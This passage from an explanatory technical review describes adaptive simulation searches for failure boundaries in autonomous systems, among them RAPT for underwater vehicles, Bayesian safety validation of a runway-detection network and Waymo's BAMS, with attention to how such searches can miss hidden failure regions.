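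To correct this, RAPT fits a classification tree to the results so far and estimates how much each input matters. It then shrinks the range of the unimportant inputs before measuring distances. With this scaling, adding irrelevant inputs reduced the search's precision by about 15%, compared with about 90% without it. Scaling also helped on a function with eight inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on a different pair of inputs. The scaled search lost some precision and coverage when it had to follow all four outputs at once, but it still did better than the Sobol design.

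But the scaling can also cause lock-in again. The program learns which inputs matter from its samples, as a GP does when fitting its length scales. Those samples may have missed a region, so the program could wrongly shrink the range of the mast's position and lower the scores in region B. Mullins considers removing unimportant inputs from the search altogether, which would make such a mistake harder to correct.

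### Two million simulated missions

For a more realistic test, Mullins used a simulated vehicle and a mission designed with engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle had to survey three areas in order of priority, surface in a transmission area during a set time window, and return to a recovery point. It also had to avoid obstacles and a no-go area. The team deliberately designed the control software to make poor decisions so that the missions would have a good mix of outcomes.

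The search varied 18 parameters, including the start time, the transmission window and the positions of five obstacles. The team submitted a million simulations chosen by a Sobol design, of which about 850,000 produced valid results, and another million chosen by the scaled nearest-neighbour search, of which about 883,000 did.

Both sets contained all four performance modes and all six types of boundary. The adaptive search put 20% fewer samples on the most common type, the boundary between safety success and total failure, and at least 50% more on each of the others. It therefore did not get stuck on the type that was easiest to find. Its samples were also about 10% closer to the boundaries on average.

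The search found one boundary that would have been hard to guess. In two nearly identical scenarios, the vehicle fails to find a way around a barrier and leaves to transmit its data. With the longer transmission window, the vehicle stays safe but doesn't finish the mission. With the shorter window, it gives up on the barrier earlier and saves enough fuel to finish, but then has to cross the no-go area to get home.

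Mullins could not calculate coverage or precision because the system's true boundaries were unknown, and the six types do not show how many separate boundaries there were. Comparing the separate failure regions in the two datasets would have tested for lock-in more directly, because the adaptive search would have missed any region that appeared only in the Sobol results.

The Sobol design could reveal some hidden regions but not others. Suppose a failure region covers a fifth of the range of each parameter it depends on, and the other parameters don't matter. The expected number of Sobol samples inside it falls quickly as more parameters become involved:

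| Parameters that define the region | Share of the scenario space | Expected samples out of 850,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 6,800 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 54 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.09 |

The final report may omit a failure region even if the search has sampled it. RAPT groups results with the clustering method DBSCAN, which in this study needed at least 20 samples close together to form a group. DBSCAN treats isolated samples as noise, so it could discard a small failure region with only a dozen samples.

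### Boundaries missed before the field tests

In November 2017, the team tested RAPT's results in the water at Keyport, using a small vehicle called an Iver2. They had already generated 150,000 scenarios, each with 13 parameters. A broad initial search produced 30,000 of these, and the adaptive search produced the other 120,000. About 123,000 ran successfully, and from these the team chose five pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary.

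The Johns Hopkins researchers were mainly interested in sub-boundaries, where the vehicle's behaviour changes in a specific way that may not affect the overall outcome. For example, it might skip a waypoint and still complete the mission. In the larger simulation study, RAPT recorded 66 detailed measurements of this kind, but only overall mission and safety success guided the search, so it sampled the main boundaries densely and the sub-boundaries thinly. Mullins warns that adaptive search can be "detrimental" for finding sub-boundaries. Using the detailed measurements to guide the search helps find them, but it divides the samples among many more boundaries and works poorly with many parameters.

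To check the ten chosen scenarios, the team ran about 2,000 slightly altered versions of each. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a sub-boundary than they had appeared in the original results. The team also found sub-boundaries that the search had missed near three of the five pairs. One depended on whether the vehicle had enough fuel to resume its survey after transmitting. Near another pair, a very small change in the transmission window determined whether the vehicle completed one, two or three survey areas.

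This is direct evidence that an adaptive search with more than 100,000 successful simulations can miss boundaries. However, these boundaries were close to scenarios the search had already tried, whereas in lock-in the missed boundary may be far away. The check could not have found a distant boundary, because all the extra runs were close to the chosen scenarios.

The team had time for only 24 runs on the water. The tidal forecasts were badly wrong and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulation, which shifted the boundaries. Two of the five scenario pairs behaved as predicted in simulation, although bad weather limited one of them to a single run of each scenario. A third pair showed the intended change at a waypoint, but the rest of the route differed. For the other two, the team had to change the battery level or the transmission window to put each pair's scenarios back on opposite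 sides of the boundary.

These tests confirmed that the simulated boundaries were real, including some the search had initially missed. They provide no evidence about how many other boundaries there were, because every run was near one the team already knew about.

### Noise can make everything look like a boundary

Currents and navigation errors can make the same mission succeed one time and fail the next. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, studied this by running 40,000 simulated scenarios ten times each. They then built an artificial function with similar noise, in which a sample close to a boundary could return the result from the other side. One setting controlled how far from the boundary this happened.

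As the noisy zone widened, the nearest-neighbour search became less precise. When the zone's standard deviation reached 0.35, the search spread its samples as evenly as the Sobol design did. Neighbouring results differed almost everywhere, so V no longer distinguished boundaries from other areas. The researchers consider even sampling appropriate here because the results contain too little information to exploit. Even sampling would also make a search more likely to reach region B, but the noise would make that region harder to recognise.

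Random errors far from any boundary are a bigger problem. Mullins tested this in the dissertation by giving every sample a fixed chance of returning the wrong mode. Precision and coverage fell steeply as that chance rose from 0 to 10%, though the adaptive search still did better than the Sobol design. A single false failure differs from the results around it, so the search runs simulations to refine a boundary that doesn't exist.

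Noise can also hide real changes in behaviour if the search measures only success or failure. In one simulated scenario, the vehicle was equally likely to get home safely or hit an obstacle, depending on whether it decided it had enough fuel to continue. Mission success varied less in this scenario than in some others, so the scenario did not stand out as a boundary. But the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply.

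In the 2019 study, boundaries based on such distances stayed in place as navigation errors grew, while those based on success or failure widened until the program classified the whole scenario space as a boundary.

### Current military use

The trade publisher UST Media reports that RAPT is available and in use. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists RAPT as one of three resources for finding boundaries automatically, along with an add-in for the JMP statistics program and a tool called MARGInS.

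The guidebook recommends such tools for covering large test spaces and choosing real-world tests. It lists two drawbacks, the need for sufficiently realistic simulations and the cost of connecting them to the statistical software. It does not list missed boundaries as a drawback, although it warns that a different method, failure path testing, can miss potential failures.

The same guidebook separately recommends automatic domain randomisation, in which a program generates a wide variety of test conditions. Testers could use random scenarios generated this way as an independent check on the adaptive search, provided the scenarios include the hidden region.

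A related approach is in use for missile defence. *Missile Defense Agency*, by the software company OptTek, describes a program that uses a GP to choose simulations for the agency. The program is meant to map how well the defence system works across a wide range of scenarios, and it considers both the predicted results and their uncertainty.

The JMP add-in is similar to RAPT but simpler. Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner developed it because they considered the Johns Hopkins software too specialised for smaller test teams. For continuous results, it multiplies the standard deviation of the five nearest results by their average distance, much like RAPT's nearest-neighbour score. For results such as pass and fail, it checks whether a sample's neighbours had a different result. It then places new scenarios midway between samples with different results, or at small random distances from likely boundary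 points.

These steps are unlikely to take the drone search from region A to region B. By default, the random shifts have a standard deviation of 7.5% of each parameter's range. If the centres of the two regions are 0.6 apart, a shift from the edge of A has a less than 1 in 500,000 chance of landing in B. The add-in also ignores inputs that appear to explain less than 5% of the variation in a result, which could exclude the mast's position if the early samples were misleading.

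It also has a separate gap-filling function, which places new scenarios in the emptiest parts of the space regardless of earlier results. Wisnowski and colleagues recommend running the boundary search repeatedly, and say that later rounds may reveal more boundaries. To find a region like B, testers would do better to alternate those rounds with gap-filling, which can place scenarios there even if no failure has been found nearby.

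## A runway detector tested with three separate scores

RAPT multiplies steepness by uncertainty, so the result is zero if either one is zero. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) instead use separate scores for exploring, refining failure boundaries and sampling likely failures. In every round, their program simulates one scenario chosen by each score. They developed the method for aircraft certification and tried it on a neural network that finds runways in camera images.

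### Fitting a Gaussian process to passes and failures

The network either detects the runway or misses it, so there is no margin to model. The program instead records a failure as a probability y of 1 − ε and a pass as a probability of ε, where ε is a small constant, and converts y into log-odds:

z = (1/s) ln(y / (1 − y))

The constant s sets how sharply the failure probability changes with z. With ε at 0.01 and s at 1, every failure becomes +4.6 and every pass becomes −4.6. The GP predicts z for untested scenarios, and 1/(1 + exp(−sz)) converts the prediction back into a failure probability p(x), apart from a small correction for ε.

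A drone that clears the mast by a centimetre gets the same score, −4.6, as one that clears it by 3 metres, so the search can't follow shrinking margins towards a hidden failure region.

Two settings partly offset this. The prior mean of z is 0, so a scenario far from every sample has a 50% predicted chance of failing. The program also fixes the length scale instead of fitting it, so unrepresentative samples can't lengthen it. With the very rough kernel (Matérn 1/2) and the values above, a single passing sample lowers the predicted chance of failure to 15% one length scale away and only to 35% two length scales away.

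### The three scores

Let L(x) be the operational likelihood, meaning how likely scenario x is in service, and let t be the number of the round. The formulas are

exploration(x) = σ(x) · L(x)^(1/αt)

boundary(x) = [p(x)(1 − p(x)) + λσ(x)] · L(x)^(1/αt)

failure(x) = [p(x) + λσ(x)] · L(x) if p(x) + λσ(x) ≥ ½, and 0 otherwise

The constant α controls how fast the influence of L fades, and λ is 0.1. For the first two scores, the program simulates the scenario with the highest value. For the third, it draws a scenario at random, with probability proportional to its score.

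Like entropy, p(1 − p) stays at its maximum on a well-sampled boundary, but the exploration score is close to 0 there. If all the drone's scenarios were equally likely, 30 of 90 simulations would go wherever σ was highest. Thirty well-spread samples would rarely miss a region the size of B. A confident prediction from the surrogate that B was safe would not keep them out, because the exploration score does not include p.

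Neither RMILE nor the Pareto choice between entropy and σ sets aside a fixed share of simulations for exploration.

### How likelihood weighting can leave a region unvisited

The factor L^(1/αt) lowers the exploration score of unlikely scenarios, but by less each round. The table gives the factor's value relative to the most likely scenario, with α set to 1. The last row is a scenario from the runway test, a 7-degree approach seen from 4 nautical miles away.

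| How much less likely the scenario is | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 30 | Round 333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1 million times | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| About 2 × 10¹⁷ times (runway example) | Almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

Suppose region B is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely scenarios. In round 10, the exploration score selects B only if σ at those scenarios is less than half of σ in B. With this kernel, a sample cuts σ by half or more only within about 0.14 length scales, so the search must sample the likely area densely before it selects B. A third of the simulations go to exploration, but the search may run all of them in likely conditions.

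If the weight did not fade, σ in the likely area would have to fall a thousandfold, which is not achievable with any realistic budget. With fading, the search covers the whole space in the limit, provided L is nonzero everywhere.

Neglecting B makes sense if the testers only want to estimate the probability of failure in service, because B contributes so little to it. But it is a mistake if they want to know every way the drone fails, or if their likelihood model is wrong and light wind is common. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this model and recommend learning it from flight data.

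### Tests with two and three failure regions

Moss and colleagues used three test functions, with one, two and three failure regions. The second, Squares, has two separate square regions, one less likely than the other. The third, Mixture, is Himmelblau's function with a threshold at which two of its four valleys merge.

The first test compared the new method with ordinary Monte Carlo sampling and an adaptive version of it, which used 252,500 evaluations per run. The new method's estimate of the failure probability settled in fewer than 1,000 evaluations. This result concerns only the accuracy of that estimate.

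They then fitted the same GP to 999 simulations chosen in different ways, with three repetitions. On Squares, the three scores gave an error of 0.7% in the failure probability, while Latin hypercube, Sobol, grid and random designs gave errors of 17% to 27%. On Mixture, the three scores gave an error of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for the grid.

The surrogate's labels are better evidence about lock-in. On Mixture, the three-score search labelled an average of 99.84% of the space correctly over three runs. By the function's formula, the smallest failure region fills about 0.7% of the space, so missing it in even one run would have pulled the average below 99.84%. The search must therefore have found all three failure regions in every run. But this was easy with 999 simulations, since 999 random simulations would miss the smallest region only about 0.1% of the time.

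A harder test removed scores one or two at a time. Each search on Squares had only 90 simulations, and the table shows averages over five runs.

| Scores used | Simulations that failed | Error in failure probability | Space labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Boundary | 41% | 94% | 4.0% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% | 4.0% |
| Exploration and boundary | 19% | 18% | 2.0% |
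| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Boundary and failure sampling | 44% | 25% | 3.5% |
| All three | 30% | 4% | 2.2% |

About 5% of the space fails, so a surrogate that labelled everything safe would mislabel about 5% of it. Every search with the exploration score mislabelled 2.0% to 2.4% of the space, compared with 3.5% to 4.0% for every search without it. Moss and colleagues conclude that boundary refinement needs exploration to avoid exploiting a single failure region. These error rates are the study's best evidence about lock-in, although the paper doesn't report how many squares each search found. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) give a similar warning about separate failures for a search led by a language model.

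The error in the estimated failure probability is a less reliable sign of missed regions. The less likely square accounts for under half of that probability, so missing it entirely would cause an error of less than 50%. The boundary-only searches had an error of 94%, so they must also have misestimated the likelier square's contribution. Using the exploration score alone estimated the probability about as well as using all three scores. Adding the other two mainly helped find more failures, about 27 per search instead of 4.

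The boundary score does not always get stuck. In a separate demonstration, Moss and colleagues made all scenarios equally likely, and the boundary score alone traced a complicated failure region in 300 simulations. With equal likelihoods, a scenario far from all samples scores 0.34, because its p is one half and its σ is about 0.9, while a well-sampled boundary scores 0.25. If the distant scenario is 1,000 times less likely than the boundary, it scores lower than the boundary until round 23. The likelihood weight may therefore be part of the reason the boundary score had trouble on Squares.

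### The runway detector

The detector is a convolutional neural network that predicts the runway's corners and outline from forward-facing camera images. The X-Plane flight simulator generated the images. The search varied the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The likelihood model assigned higher likelihood to slopes near 3 degrees and to short distances. A scenario counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway.

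After 333 rounds, the search had run 999 simulations and found 571 failures. Sampling from the likelihood model would have found about six. The estimated probability of failure settled at 0.58% after just over 400 simulations.

The search found failures in several separate regions, so it did not lock in to the first one. Moss and colleagues don't give the number of regions, and they didn't run any other search on the detector, so it's unclear whether a search with a single score would have missed any. The count of 571 failures isn't evidence either way, because a third of the simulations deliberately targeted predicted failures. The stable probability estimate isn't evidence either, because missing an unlikely region would barely change it.

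At the time, the method was supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Later work on runway vision added checks during the landing. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the predicted runway points with the runway's known shape and rejects predictions that don't fit. Such a check can catch some errors in conditions that no earlier search tested.

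### Waymo's search through recorded drives

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, looked for near-accidents in 44,911 recorded stretches of driving. Their method, BAMS, needs a numerical margin. They used the time to collision and set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings failed.

BAMS chooses the simulation that should leave the lowest average value of p(1 − p) across all the recordings. As with SUR, the averaging makes lock-in less likely. It also weights situations by likelihood, because common kinds of driving appear in more recordings and so count for more. A rare failure with few similar recordings has little influence on the choice.

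Each search could use the equivalent of 50 full simulations, with the first 20 chosen at random. BAMS could also run noisier simulations that each counted as about a sixth of a full one. Sinha and colleagues then drew a further sample guided by the surrogate's predictions and calculated recall, the share of all failing recordings that appeared in that sample. They also ran a test on a function with two separate failure regions, where the limit was only 20.

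| Method | Recall, recorded drives | Recall, two-region function |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51% | 100% |
| Random choice with cheap simulations | 46% | 54% |
| BAMS's score, full simulations only | 39% | 92% |
| Random choice, full simulations only | 37% | 39% |
| Cross-entropy method | 10% | Not reported |

The cross-entropy method, the failure-seeking sampler in this comparison, repeatedly fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the five most dangerous results and samples from it. Sinha and colleagues say it collapsed onto some of the failure regions. It also had no GP, so how it chose simulations can't explain the whole gap. They did not test a sampler that used σ alone.

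The score improved on random choice by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the recorded drives, but by much more on the two-region function. On that function, BAMS found both regions in all ten runs (100% recall), even though ten random starting samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. However, the function's margin is based on the distance to the nearer region's centre, so every result helps locate a region. For the drone, results outside region B may not help locate it.

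Sinha and colleagues illustrate diversity on the recorded drives with five recordings per method, picked to be as different from each other as possible, but they do not count distinct failures. The recordings from BAMS include busy intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, while those from random choice with low-compute simulations differ mainly in the type of road.

### Coverage-aware testing with paired systems

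The August 2026 study *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* uses a proxy that takes few resources to run, such as a simulator, to choose tests for a target system that takes many. Its method groups the tested scenarios into clusters and shortlists candidates that are far from all clusters or fall between them. It then keeps the candidates it predicts will cause failures, sorts them into new clusters and tests one from each.

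To predict failures, the program corrects the surrogate with results from the proxy:

prediction = average of (ŷ − βy) over n nearby scenarios + β × average of y over k others nearby

Here ŷ is the surrogate's prediction of how badly the target will do, and y is the proxy's result. The factor β is larger when the two vary together.

The shortlist depends on distance instead of σ, so a long length scale can't keep region B off it. But the next step discards scenarios that the program predicts will pass. If the surrogate confidently labels B safe, the program tests it only if the proxy's failures there raise the prediction enough. In one driving task, the proxy and surrogate were only weakly correlated in the failure regions, so β was close to 0 and the proxy had little influence. Moss and colleagues' exploration score doesn't exclude scenarios because they are predicted to pass.

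The study measures diversity by the average squared distance between the failures found, not by the number of failure regions. If the drone search found nine failures in A and one in B, with the regions' centres 0.6 apart, it would score about 0.09. Ten failures spread along a single region, a narrow strip across the square, would score higher, at about 0.17.

An experiment on vision failures in real driving footage used a synthetic copy as the proxy. It compared the full method with versions that only explored or only sought failures.

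| Version | Tests that failed | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Exploration only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Failure-seeking only | 32% | 0.48 |
| Failure-seeking with clustering | 30% | 0.60 |

Searching only for failures found more of them but in a narrower part of the space, while exploration alone found fewer over a wider part. In a robot-grasping task, where the only outcomes were success and failure, the version without the exploration step did no better than random testing. The study attributes this to that version's dependence on the failures in the initial samples.

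The researchers also compared their method with BAMS on a real four-legged robot, using 30 walking commands per search and two repetitions. Their method found failures in 60% of its tests and BAMS in 50%, but only their method found the most severe failures. They report that BAMS concentrated its tests near the failure threshold and around failures it had found early, and the latter resembles lock-in. BAMS's score is meant to favor tests near the threshold, where p(1 − p) is highest, which would help testers who wanted to map the boundary instead of finding the worst failures.
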